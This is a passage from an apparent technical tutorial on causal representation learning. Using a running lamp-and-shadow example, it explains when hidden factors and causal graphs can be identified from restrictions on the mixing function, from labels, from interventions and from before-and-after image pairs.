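If all the data come from one environment, the model has to be more restrictive. The classic restriction is linearity. Linear ICA recovers the factors up to order and scale if x = Az with an invertible matrix A, the factors z are independent, and at most one of them is normal. A researcher can partly check these assumptions by testing whether the recovered coordinates are independent and whether more than one looks normal. If the coordinates are dependent, the linear model is wrong. Even if they pass both tests, a nonlinear model with different factors could fit the same data, so linearity has to be assumed.

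Non-normality can also reveal the direction of an arrow, as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain in their review. With normal noise, the positions of the lamp and the shadow fit either direction equally well. Suppose instead that u₁ and u₂ are uniform with equal variances. In the correct direction, subtracting the lamp's effect from the shadow leaves u₂, which is independent of the lamp. In the reverse direction, subtracting the shadow's supposed effect from the lamp leaves ½(u₁ + u₂). The reverse model fails because this remainder is uncorrelated with the shadow, u₂ − u₁, but not independent of it. When the shadow is at an extreme, the remainder must be close to zero.

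This requires observing the positions themselves. If we see only images that a camera produces as a linear function of the positions, linear ICA recovers the noise terms and the overall linear map from noise to image. That map combines the causal model, which takes noise to positions, with the camera, which takes positions to images, and the data don't determine how to separate the two.

### Factors that act in perpendicular directions

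For nonlinear mixing, non-normality is no longer enough, but one can restrict the mixing function in other ways. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, assume that each factor influences the observation in its own way, without any fine-tuning to the others. They compare this to a party where several people talk at once: the speakers do not choose where to stand to suit one another or the microphones. To make this precise they look at ∂g/∂z_i, the direction and speed at which the observation changes as factor i moves, and require these directions to be perpendicular at every point. They measure violations by

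Σ_i ln‖∂g/∂z_i‖ − ln|det J|,

where J is the matrix with those directions as its columns. The measure is zero if they are perpendicular and positive otherwise. The motivation is that two directions drawn at random in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

The assumption can be badly misleading when there are few dimensions. In the example of two light sensors with readings x₁ = 2z₁ + z₃ and x₂ = z₃, the true model scores ln 2 + ln √2 − ln 2, or about 0.35. The false model, rotated by 45 degrees, scores 0.11, and the coordinates that the VAE's bias selects score 0. Lower scores are better, so the criterion ranks both wrong answers above the right one. If the first sensor responded to the lamp alone, the true model would score 0 and the rotated one 0.22, and the criterion would rank them correctly. An image with thousands of pixels is a more favourable case.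 *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to observations with more dimensions than there are factors.

Gresele and colleagues prove that the criterion excludes some well-known false solutions. It excludes the construction that builds independent coordinates from conditional probabilities whenever the observed variables are dependent. It also excludes the bent version of the 45-degree rotation, provided that g preserves angles and at least one factor is non-normal. They do not prove that it excludes every false solution, and *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) states that the criterion is too weak for identifiability in the most general case.

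They trained 50 models per setting to recover five or seven factors. Most models fitted the data well with or without a penalty on the measure, but those trained with the penalty recovered the factors better, as measured by MCC and a second score. The true mixing functions in these experiments satisfied the assumption exactly. In another test, they used random neural networks that violated it. The violation grew with the number of layers, but false solutions typically still scored worse than the true one.

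Researchers could measure whether the true factors act in perpendicular directions only if they already knew those factors. With real data, they can check whether some perpendicular model fits, but in the sensor example such a model always exists and is wrong.

### Measurements that depend on few factors

Another restriction is that each measurement responds to only some of the factors. Suppose there are five light sensors. Sensors a and b respond to the lamp alone, c and d to the wall alone, and e to the average of the two, each with a little noise of its own. Sensors a to d are anchor features, which each depend on a single factor. After the 45-degree rotation, sensors a to d would each respond to both w₁ and w₂. Sensor e would respond to w₂ alone, but no sensor would respond to w₁ alone, so requiring an anchor for every factor rules out this rotation.

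Anchors also leave a mark in the covariance matrix of the measurements. In the example, a and b have covariance 1, a and e have covariance ½, and a and c have covariance 0. Under the conditions of *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021), two anchors of the same factor always have a larger covariance than an anchor and a non-anchor, so with enough data one can pick out the anchors. The method itself, a sparse VAE, does not search the covariance matrix, because someone would have to decide how close two entries must be to count as equal. It uses a prior that pushes most of the links from factors to measurements to zero. (Additive decoders, which draw separate parts of an image from separate groups of factors, restrict the mixing in a related way.)

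The covariance pattern is visible in the data, but what it means is less clear. If a and b both responded to the sum of the lamp and the wall, they would look like anchors of a single factor. Recognizing that they aren't requires knowledge of the sensors.

Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, assume that the factors are discrete, which removes the need for anchors. Their typical case is a school test, where each hidden factor is a skill that a pupil has or lacks, and each question draws on some of the skills. The skills may cause one another. The theorem needs only one observational distribution.

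Discreteness helps because a finite set of states has no continuous rotations. Two binary skills give four states. Once the method has determined how likely each state is and how pupils in it answer, only the labels of the states remain ambiguous. Most of the 24 ways to permute those labels entangle the skills. For example, one permutation keeps skill 1 but replaces skill 2 with "has exactly one of the two skills".

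Zhang and colleagues exclude such rivals with a subset condition: the questions that depend on one skill must not all be among the questions that depend on another. The rival violates this condition because a question that tested only the old skill 2 depends on both skill 1 and the new variable, since both are needed to work out whether the pupil has skill 2. Every question therefore depends on skill 1, and the questions that depend on the new variable are a subset of them. The subset condition cuts the 24 permutations to 8, which only swap the skills or exchange "has" and "lacks". If we also assume that pupils with all the skills a question needs score higher on it than pupils who lack any of them, only the swap remains.

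The theorem also requires at least 2K + 1 questions for K skills, with each skill appearing in several of them. These questions may depend on many other skills too, which is why Zhang and colleagues regard their conditions as often milder than requiring anchor features. The guarantee holds for all parameter values except a negligible set. It is weaker for the causal graph than for the skills, because the method recovers the graph only up to Markov equivalence and so cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same conditional independences. For example, if there are only two skills and one causes the other, the method does not reveal which is the cause.

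In practice they fit the model by penalised likelihood, draw artificial pupils from the fitted distribution of skills, and run a standard graph-search algorithm on them. On educational assessment data and synthetic images, they report that the learned factors match the known concepts closely. A researcher can also use the fitted links between skills and questions to check whether the estimated model meets the subset condition. The researcher has to assume that the skills are all-or-nothing, and also how many there are. The all-or-nothing assumption is natural for a diagnosis but poor for a continuous quantity such as the position of a lamp on a rail.

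### Labels for the factors

The most direct kind of extra information is a set of labels, such as the measured position of the lamp in each training image. With labels, one can simply train a network to predict the factors. A generative model with labelled factors can also produce new images in which one factor has changed, but only if its prior fits the way the factors depend on one another.

Yang and colleagues' CausalVAE builds a causal model into the VAE. The encoder first turns an image into independent noise terms e, and a causal layer turns those into factors:

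z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹e.

Here I is the identity matrix and A_ij is the strength of the effect of factor i on factor j. In the lamp example, the only nonzero entry is A₁₂ = −1, so the formula gives z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = −e₁ + e₂. The labels set the centre of the prior for each factor, as in iVAE. They also help to fit A, because the graph should predict each label from the labels of its causes. A penalty keeps the graph free of loops. Another layer computes each factor from its parents, so that a change to a cause spreads to its effects and not the other way round.

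Yang and colleagues used the maximal information coefficient to score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the learned coordinates depend on the labels. The Pendulum dataset shows a pendulum with its shadow, the Flow dataset shows water running out of a vessel, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

| Dataset | Labels and causal layer | Labels only | Neither labels nor the parent-to-child layer |
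|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 | 93.8 | 21.2 |
| Flow | 72.1 | 75.5 | 22.8 |
| CelebA, smiling | 83.7 | 78.8 | 27.2 |
| CelebA, beards | 92.3 | 89.8 | 11.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the labels. The causal layer adds a few points on three datasets, less than the reported errors, and loses a few on Flow. Its contribution is the ability to intervene. When Yang and colleagues changed the "smile" coordinate, the mouth in the generated picture changed too, while changing "mouth open" did not affect the smile.

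Why not keep the ordinary independent prior and add a term for the labels? Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, prove that this can fail even with labels. Their total loss is L_gen + λL_sup, where L_gen measures how badly the model fits the images and L_sup how badly its coordinates match the labels. If the factors cause one another, a model with separate factors and an independent prior has some minimum fitting loss a > 0. An entangled model can bring that loss to zero, at the price of a worse match with the labels. The entangled model therefore wins whenever

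λ < a / (extra label loss of the entangled model).

For the lamp and its shadow, a is at least their total correlation, 0.35 nats. If entangling them raises the label loss by 0.1, the entangled model scores better on the training objective for any λ below 3.5. A larger λ could prevent this, but nobody can calculate the threshold in real applications, and a very large λ makes it hard for the model to learn to generate images.

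Shen and colleagues' method, DEAR, replaces the independent prior with a structural causal model and learns the strengths of its causal links along with the rest of the model. The two losses then no longer conflict. Given unlimited network capacity and a causal prior flexible enough to contain the true distribution, the best solution separates the factors. Shen and colleagues note that this is not a general guarantee of disentanglement, because it uses labels of the true factors. DEAR also needs to know the causal order of the factors, or a graph that contains all the true arrows and perhaps some extra ones. Komanduri and colleagues describe it as needing access to all the causal variables. Shen and colleagues' stated requirement is slightly weaker, since DEAR needs labels only for the factors of interest, on as few as about 100 images, and uses spare coordinates to represent everything else.

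They tested whether the separated factors help with a later task. On CelebA, they defined a target category from six facial attributes and arranged the training images so that the target agreed with an open mouth 80% of the time. The test images lacked this correlation. On the worst-affected group of images, classifiers built on DEAR were about 76% accurate, compared with between 50% and 65% for the alternatives, some of which had the same labels. DEAR still reached 74% when only the causal order was known. The result is encouraging, but the task suited DEAR because the target was a combination of the attributes it had learned to separate.

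Later methods place fewer restrictions on the form of the causal model. *FlexCausal* (2026), for example, gives each factor a block of coordinates and allows nonlinear effects, but it still uses labels.

Labels make separation much easier to check than any of the other kinds of information. A researcher can hold back some labelled images and test whether each coordinate tracks its own factor, and whether changing one coordinate leaves the other labels unchanged. The causal graph is harder to check. Observational data do not generally determine the order of the factors, so Shen and colleagues assume it, while CausalVAE learns the graph from the labels and relies on the form of its equations to choose directions. A missing label can also lead to a wrong graph in both methods. If the lamp and the wall's shade both depended on the time of day and nobody recorded the time, a model with only those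 two factors could represent their correlation only as an arrow between them.

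## What do interventions reveal about factors that cause one another?

A model that assumes independent factors describes the lamp and its shadow with the wrong pair of variables, the lamp's position z₁ and the object's sway u₂. Interventions can rule out this pair, because moving the shadow with a projector doesn't change the sway. Suppose the learner has images from an observational environment, which has no interventions, and from several others, each with an intervention on one factor. The images are unpaired, so no two show the same scene before and after an intervention.

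### One changed term in the density

In an SCM, the joint density of the factors is a product with one term per factor, namely the density of that factor given its parents. For the lamp and the shadow,

ln p(z₁, z₂) = ln p(z₁) + ln p(z₂ | z₁).

An intervention on one factor replaces that factor's term in the log-density of an image and leaves the other factors' terms unchanged. The log-density also includes a correction for how the camera stretches space (the logarithm of a Jacobian determinant), which cancels when we compare environments, as it did for the two rooms with different walls.

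In the running example, z₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and z₂ = −z₁ + u₂. Suppose someone now moves the lamp about at random, so that its variance becomes 4. The shadow still follows the lamp by the same rule, so its term cancels too, and

ln p_before(x) − ln p_after(x) = −⅜z₁² + ln 2.

The shadow's position does not appear on the right-hand side, even though its variance has risen from 2 to 5. The ratio therefore gives z₁², just as the two rooms gave the square of the wall's shade. If the intervention had instead moved the mean of the lamp's position to 1 and kept the variance at 1, the right-hand side would be ½ − z₁, which gives the lamp's position up to shift and scale.

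This intervention gives no information about the shadow. One intervention is enough to find the direction of the arrow between two measured variables with no hidden common cause, but von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that it is not enough when the variables themselves are hidden. The false pair of lamp and sway, with no arrow between them, still fits both environments. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a numerical example of this kind and prove that, in the worst case, recovery is impossible if even one factor has no intervention of its own.

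### Hard and soft interventions on the shadow

Now suppose someone screens off the real shadow and projects a patch at random positions with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-ratio is

−½(z₁ + z₂)² + ½z₂² = −½z₁² − z₁z₂.

The ratio alone does not isolate the shadow. It depends on both factors, because the old term for the shadow involved its parent. But the shadow is independent of the lamp in the projector environment, so the learner can require its second coordinate to be independent of the lamp's position there. If that coordinate is z₂ + cz₁, its covariance with the lamp's position in this environment is c, so c has to be 0. This rules out the sway, which has c = 1.

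The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues extends this to nonlinear coordinates. At every lamp position, the second coordinate must map the same distribution of patch positions to the same distribution of values. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do this, and a smooth coordinate cannot switch between them as the lamp moves. The second coordinate must therefore be a function of the patch position alone.

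A soft intervention does not give the learner this independence. Suppose someone hangs the object at another height, so that z₂ = −2z₁ + u₂. We can then compare the shadow with the rival coordinate v = z₂ + 2z₁.

| Environment | Shadow z₂ | Rival v |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −z₁ + u₂ | z₁ + u₂ |
| Lamp moved at random | −z₁ + u₂ | z₁ + u₂ |
| Object hung at another height | −2z₁ + u₂ | u₂ |

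Both columns are proper causal models, and with a suitable mixing function both produce exactly the same images. In the rival model, the last environment is a hard intervention that cuts v off from the lamp. So the learner can't determine from the images whether the intervention was hard or soft, and a method that assumes it was hard will wrongly return v while fitting the data perfectly.

Interventions that change only the noise, such as a stronger draught, reveal even less, because a model with no arrow between the lamp and the sway then fits every environment. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows that when all the interventions are of this type, every causal graph is compatible with the data.

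### An algorithm for the linear case

Squires and colleagues assume that the factors affect one another linearly and that the mixing is linear too. Their proof is an algorithm, which we can follow with two light sensors that respond to the lamp and the shadow:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂
x₂ = z₂.

In the observational environment, the two readings are uncorrelated and both have variance 2, so we cannot infer any structure from them. The algorithm uses the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a linear model, this matrix is a sum with one term per factor, like the log-density above.

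1. Compute the precision matrix in each environment and subtract the observational one. With the lamp's variance raised to 4, the difference has rows (−3, 3)/16 and (3, −3)/16. In the projector environment the rows are (−1, −1)/4 and (−1, 3)/4.
2. Look for a difference of rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. Only an intervention on a factor without parents produces this. Here the lamp environment qualifies, and its rows point in the direction (1, −1). The first coordinate is therefore x₁ − x₂, which equals 2z₁.
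3. Remove this direction from the other differences and repeat. In the projector environment the direction (1, 1) remains, which gives x₁ + x₂ = 2(z₁ + z₂). The algorithm needed the lamp's direction to explain this environment, so it records the lamp as an ancestor of the second factor.
4. In the projector environment, subtract from the second coordinate whatever part the first one predicts. Since the lamp and the patch are independent there, the remainder is 2z₂, the shadow up to scale.
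5. Return to the observational environment and fit the causal model to the recovered factors. The slope of the shadow on the lamp comes out as −1.

Only the fourth step needs a hard intervention. If the object had been hung at another height instead, this step would have returned 2(z₂ + 2z₁), which is the rival v up to scale.

Estimated matrices never have rank exactly one, so Squires and colleagues count a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for at least 99% of the total. In tests on 500 random models with five factors and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000.

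### What different theorems assume

Other theorems allow nonlinear mixing or nonlinear effects between factors. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) makes almost no assumptions about how the factors depend on one another but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. Buchholz and colleagues mostly restrict how the factors depend on one another and assume little about the mixing function. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) covers both linear and general mixing. In the table, "any" mixing means any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The results in every row except the one for known pairs also use an observational environment.

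| Theorem | Model of the factors | Mixing | Interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard per factor | Factors up to order and scale; full graph |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per factor | Which factors are ancestors of which |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One per factor, which fixes it at a constant | Factors up to order, shift and scale |
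| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Any | One hard per factor | Factors up to order and scale; full graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Any | One soft per factor that changes more than the noise | Which factors are ancestors of which |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, two factors | Any | One hard per factor | Factors element-wise; full graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any number of factors | Any | Two hard per factor, in known pairs | Factors element-wise; full graph |
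| Varici and colleagues | Any | Linear | One hard per factor | Factors up to order and scale; full graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Any | Two hard per factor, in unknown pairs | Factors element-wise; full graph |

Ahuja and colleagues assume that the true and learned decoders are polynomials of the same degree. The learned coordinates must then be linear functions of the true factors plus a constant, because a higher power would raise the degree. If the lamp is fixed in place in some images and one learned coordinate is required to stay constant across them, that coordinate cannot depend on the other factors, which still vary freely, so it must represent the lamp's position. This argument does not use the causal graph. It works equally well without an intervention if the learner selects ordinary images in which the lamp happens to be at one spot, but the learner must already be able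 to recognise that spot.

For general mixing, interventions that fix a factor at one constant are less useful. The images with a bolted lamp form a lower-dimensional set than the others, so the density ratio does not exist, and Buchholz and colleagues show by counterexample that their result fails for such interventions. Their result relies on the factors being normally distributed. Normal factors caused the rotation problem within a single environment, but across environments they make every log-ratio a quadratic function of the factors, with few enough terms to determine the mixing function up to a linear map. Buchholz and colleagues then use the linear theory of Squires and colleagues to recover the factors.

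Buchholz and colleagues turned this into a training method in which a network learns to distinguish the images of each interventional environment from observational ones. The network's last layer has the form of the quadratic log-ratio. On simulated data with five factors and 20 observed variables, the mean correlation with the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary VAE. On rendered images of two, five and ten balls, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.94, while the VAE never exceeded 0.31. All of these interventions shifted the mean of the targeted factor. Without such shifts the theorem still holds, but training often failed to find the best solution.

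If neither the causal model nor the mixing has a known form, the theorems for more than two factors use two different hard interventions on each factor. The log-ratio between these two interventions does not depend on the factor's parents. For example, if the projector places the patch around 0 in one environment and around 2 in another, with variance 1 both times, the log-ratio is 2 − 2z₂, which depends only on the shadow.

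With two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only one hard intervention on each, but they also assume "genericity", meaning that the old and new mechanisms are not finely tuned to each other. This assumption excludes rival models that swap the two targets. They also tried three factors with one intervention each, which their theorem does not cover. They could generally still identify the correct targets by how well the model fitted, and they recovered the factors approximately. Two interventions per factor may therefore be unnecessary in practice.

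### Looking for sparse changes

Varici and colleagues use the score, the gradient of the log-density, which measures how fast the log-density changes along each coordinate. For the two projector environments, the difference between the scores is the gradient of 2 − 2z₂, which is (0, −2) and has one nonzero entry. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the difference becomes (√2, −√2), which has two nonzero entries, so mixing the coordinates makes the same change look less sparse.

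Their algorithm for general mixing uses this as its criterion. It estimates the score of the images in each environment and takes the difference between each pair of environments that share a target. Multiplying this difference by the Jacobian of a candidate decoder converts it into the candidate's coordinates, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate new scores for every candidate. It then picks the encoder and decoder that reconstruct the images perfectly and give the converted differences the fewest nonzero entries.

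We can find the graph by comparing the observational environment with a single intervention on each factor. For the projector, the difference is the gradient of −½z₁² − z₁z₂, which has nonzero entries for both the lamp and the shadow, so the lamp is a parent of the shadow.

The same algebra shows that one supposed benefit of recovering the factors does not depend on recovering them. Suppose the learner has seen images with the lamp moved and images with the patch projected, but never both at once. Each intervention swaps one term of the density, so the density of images under both is

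p_both(x) = p_lamp(x) p_projector(x) / p_observational(x).

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a density of images. Varici and colleagues use the corresponding identity for scores to predict unseen combinations of interventions without learning any factors. Yi and colleagues give a more general condition under which two models that agree on the observed environments must also agree on an unseen one.

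### What soft interventions leave open

With three factors, soft interventions can also hide which arrows exist. Suppose a light meter lies on the floor in view of the camera, and its reading depends on both positions:

z₃ = z₁ + z₂ + u₃.

Someone then tilts the meter, a soft intervention that changes the rule to z₃ = 4z₁ + 2z₂ + u₃. A rival model uses the coordinates v₂ = z₂ + 3z₁ and v₃ = z₃ + 2z₁, so v₃ equals v₂ + u₃ before the tilt and 2v₂ + u₃ after it. In this model the lamp affects v₂ and v₂ affects v₃, but the lamp has no direct arrow to v₃. The rival model also fits the environments in which someone moves the lamp or rehangs the object. The learner can therefore conclude that the lamp comes before the shadow and the shadow before the meter, but not whether the lamp acts on the meter directly. Squires and colleagues and Buchholz and colleagues show that, with one soft intervention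 per factor in a linear model, a learner can in general recover no more than this ancestor order.

More variation helps. If someone tilts the meter a second time, so that z₃ = 2z₁ + 3z₂ + u₃, the rival then needs a direct arrow from the lamp, and no other choice of coordinates avoids that arrow across the untilted position and both tilts. A strongly nonlinear mechanism can have a similar effect within a single intervention because its slope changes with its input. Varici and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per factor is enough to recover the full graph when the mixing is linear and the effects between factors are sufficiently nonlinear.

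Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, drop the requirement that each environment changes only one factor. Several mechanisms may change at once, and which ones change is unknown. For linear causal models, they still recover the complete graph (Varici and colleagues list non-normal noise among the conditions). However, each recovered factor can still be mixed with its "surrounding" parents, which are the parents it shares with all of its children.

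In the example, the lamp surrounds the shadow because it also has an arrow to the shadow's only child, the meter. If we replace the shadow with z₂ + cz₁, the substitution can't be detected, because the strength of the arrow from the lamp to the meter changes to compensate. If the meter responded only to the shadow, the same substitution would require a new arrow from the lamp to the meter. Knowing the graph would then rule out the substitution, and the shadow could be recovered separately from the lamp. If a factor has no children, all of its parents surround it, so knowing the graph doesn't rule out such substitutions.

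Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this ambiguity is basically unavoidable in their setting and persists for nonparametric models with groups of soft interventions on single factors. How much it matters depends on which coordinate we change. With a mixed coordinate z₂ + cz₁, we can still move the shadow alone by changing that coordinate and holding the lamp's fixed. But if we change the lamp's coordinate and hold the mixed one fixed, the shadow in the generated picture moves by the wrong amount. A model avoids this error if it uses the causal graph to update the mixed coordinate when the lamp moves, which is a practical reason to recover the graph together with the factors.

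Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, reach the same level of recovery when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. In their basic model, each factor is a function of its parents plus normal noise, and the functions and noise may differ between environments. The direction of the arrows comes from third derivatives of the log-density. If a factor has no children, it appears only in its own term, which is

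−(z_i − f_i(parents))² / 2σ_i²

plus a constant. The second derivative with respect to z_i is −1/σ_i², a constant, so differentiating once more gives zero. A factor with children also appears inside their functions, where it generally produces nonzero third derivatives. The method finds a factor without children, reads off its parents, sets it aside and repeats.

This requires many environments. Ng and colleagues give the minimum as

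3n + 3E + T − 2S + 1,

where n is the number of factors and S is the number without children. E and T count the edges and triangles in an undirected graph that joins every two factors which remain dependent given all the others. For a chain from lamp to shadow to meter this comes to 14 environments, compared with four (one observational and three with hard interventions) in the linear theorem of Squires and colleagues. The effects must also be nonlinear in at least some environments, since otherwise all the third derivatives vanish. Ng and colleagues tested the method on simulations with three factors and leave real data to future work. In a revised version of the paper, posted in 2026, they withdrew an earlier claim that their result was stronger than that of Jin and Syrgkanis.

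### How many experiments, and how much data?

All the theorems so far assume that the learner knows the exact distribution of images in each environment, and they don't establish how many images it takes to get close. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) work this out for linear models in *Beyond identifiability*. They also reduce the number of environments by letting each intervention act on many factors.

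If each experiment intervenes on a single factor, identifying all the factors takes at least one experiment per factor in the worst case. If each experiment changes many factors at once, the number needed can grow with the logarithm of the number of factors. The list of experiments that targeted a factor then identifies it. Lee and colleagues require that for any two factors, some experiment targets the first but not the second, and another targets the second but not the first. Ten experiments can meet this requirement for up to 252 factors if each factor is targeted in a different set of five. No method can improve on logarithmic growth, because the required number grows that fast even when the variables are measured and the targets are known.

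The learner doesn't know these lists in advance. The method recovers them in the first of three steps:

1. In each experiment, the targeted factors stop varying altogether, so the data vary only in the directions of the remaining factors. The number of dimensions that several experiments share equals the number of factors that all of them left alone. From these counts the method reconstructs which factors each experiment targeted.
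2. To find how one factor affects the observations, the method takes all the experiments that left it alone and intersects their spaces of variation. Every other factor is frozen in at least one of them, so a single direction survives. The set of these directions is the mixing matrix, and inverting it gives the factors.
3. The graph comes from two observational datasets in which the noise has different strengths. The ratio of the two noise variances must differ from factor to factor. Under this condition, a comparison of the two covariance matrices (a generalised eigenvalue problem) shows which factors have arrows between them.

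With n samples and p observed variables, the error in the mixing matrix, averaged over factors, is at most of the order of

√(r log(pn) / n),

where r is the largest number of factors that any environment leaves free to vary. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. The only earlier error bound that Lee and colleagues know of, for interventions on single factors, shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much. To recover the graph exactly with high probability, the weakest arrow must have a strength of at least the order of √(d² log(pn) / n), where d is the number of factors. Twice as many factors thus need roughly four times as many samples to detect arrows of the same strength.

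These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The mixing must be linear with no measurement noise, and each intervention must set its targets to a constant, which removes both their parents' effects and their own noise. Deleting a gene might come close to this, but a drug that halves its activity would not. The factor would still vary, so the first step would have no missing dimension to count. Sensor noise causes a similar problem because it makes the data vary in every direction.

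*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) presents a method that allows for measurement noise. The method pools information across environments and alternates between estimating the factors behind each observation and updating the linear mixing. It was more accurate than the alternatives on synthetic data and on partly simulated single-cell data. However, it requires the causal graph and the target of every intervention to be known, and it assumes that the factors act on the observations in perpendicular directions.

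### Do real interventions change one factor at a time?

Most of the theorems in the table need interventions that each change a single factor. Jin and Syrgkanis call this unrealistic, since an experimenter can hardly target a factor that nobody has identified. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make an equally demanding assumption, that we know which pairs of environments share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that for interventions on single factors, this amounts to knowing all the targets, up to the names of the factors.

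The usual defence of this assumption is that some experimental tools are selective by design. Squires and colleagues consider a cell whose hidden factors are protein concentrations and the locations of its parts, with each environment exposing it to a different small molecule. Under their assumption, each molecule changes one mechanism, and full recovery requires it to disrupt that mechanism completely. They do not expect all small molecules to be this selective, and suggest filtering for those that are. Ng and colleagues note that soft interventions are common in genomics, such as using RNA interference to reduce a gene's activity. Varici and colleagues note that an intervention on one joint of a robot arm can also be soft, because the angles that joint can reach may still depend on the other joints.

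Violations of the assumption that each environment has one target can sometimes be detected. Suppose that whoever moves the lamp also stirs up the air, so that the variance of the sway rises from 1 to 4 and the variance of the lamp rises too. The difference between the precision matrices then has rank two instead of one. If the projector provides the only other environment, no difference has rank one. But a graph without loops always has at least one factor without parents, so the assumption must be false. Squires and colleagues propose a statistical test of such implications, which in their simulations reliably distinguished data that met the assumption from data that did not.

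Other violations can't be detected from the data. Suppose the lamp's position z₁ and the wall's shade z₃ are independent with variance 1, and the room has two dials. The first changes the variance of (z₁ − z₃)/√2, and the second changes the variance of (z₁ + z₃)/√2. Each dial affects both the lamp and the wall, but a model that treats these two rotated coordinates as the factors fits the data from every environment, with each dial changing only one factor. A method based on single-factor interventions will therefore return the rotated coordinates. That is a mistake if we want to move the lamp by hand, but not if we can only turn the dials.

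## What can be learned from before-and-after pairs and from time series?

So far, the learner has had a separate collection of images for each intervention, and no scene appeared twice. Suppose instead that the camera takes one picture, someone changes one thing, and the camera takes another before anything else can change. In the first picture, the lamp is at 1 and the object's sway is 0.5, so the shadow is at −0.5. If someone moves the lamp to 2, the shadow moves to −1.5. If someone projects a patch at 0.8 instead, the lamp stays at exactly 1.

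Separate samples show only how the distribution of positions changed. A before-and-after pair also shows what stayed fixed, because its two images share the noise of every factor that the intervention didn't target. When the lamp moves, the sway (z₁ + z₂) is 0.5 in both images, and when the projector comes on, z₁ is the same in both. Two unrelated images contain four free numbers, but a pair with one intervention contains only three. Pairs with a moved lamp and pairs with a projected patch therefore lie on two different surfaces in a four-dimensional space, so a learner can in principle sort the pairs by target without being told which intervention occurred.

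### Pairs with independent factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied pairs of images whose underlying factors are independent. The second image keeps some of the first image's factor values and has new random values for the others, and the learner doesn't know which factors were kept. For example, if the factors are the lamp's position and the wall's shade, one of them might change in each pair. When the lamp moves by 1, both coordinates change by 0.71 if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. A model that allows only one coordinate to change per pair therefore can't use the rotated axes.

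The theorem guarantees element-wise recovery if the mixing function is smooth and invertible and the number of factors that change in each pair is known. For every factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. This condition fails if two factors always change together.

The number of changes is usually unknown, so their method, Ada-GVAE, estimates it. For each coordinate, the encoder gives one normal distribution per image, and the method computes the KL divergence between the two. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so only the third coordinate counts as changed. The method replaces the two distributions of each unchanged coordinate with their average, and the decoder has to reconstruct both images from the result.

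Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on image pairs from five datasets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. Ada-GVAE consistently scored higher on disentanglement than the unsupervised methods, and did best when few factors changed per pair. The reconstruction loss on pairs was also enough to choose among trained models without labels, whereas the earlier study of 12,600 unsupervised models found no reliable way to do this. However, the experimenters made the pairs by independently resampling the datasets' known factors, so the data satisfied the independence assumption by construction.

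### Pairs with causally related factors

The lamp and its shadow do not fit this scheme, because moving the lamp changes both positions. A method that looks for a coordinate that stays fixed when the lamp moves will find the sway instead of the shadow. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved that pairs can nevertheless identify the factors element-wise, together with the full causal graph. Their main assumptions are:

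- The learner knows the number of factors, and each factor is a real number.
- Each intervention is hard, gives its target a random new value and acts on at most one factor.
- Every factor has a nonzero probability of being the target.
- The mixing function is smooth and invertible, and each factor is a smooth invertible function of its own noise once its parents are fixed.

The learner needs only one kind of hard intervention per factor and does not need to know which factor each intervention targets. For more than two factors, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for unpaired data requires more than this.

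The proof starts from the separate surfaces. Any other model that fits the pairs must divide them into the same groups, so each of its interventions corresponds to one of the true ones. As in the argument for unpaired images, the projected patch is independent of the lamp, which rules out the sway as the projector's target. The graph then follows from how the factors respond to each intervention, since moving the lamp shifts the shadow but projecting a patch doesn't move the lamp.

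Learning from pairs still requires hard interventions. If someone rehangs the object instead of using the projector, the rival coordinate z₂ + 2z₁ from the previous section fits the pairs as well as the shadow does. Brehmer and colleagues think the need for hard interventions is probably the biggest mismatch between their theory and real systems.

The restriction to real numbers also matters. Suppose the factors are the directions of two dials, and the second dial turns with the first, apart from some noise. If an experimenter spins the second dial to a uniformly random direction, the angle between the dials is also uniformly random, wherever the first one points. If the first dial's direction is uniformly random too, every pair also fits a model in which the second factor is this angle and no arrow connects the factors.

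### The implicit latent causal model

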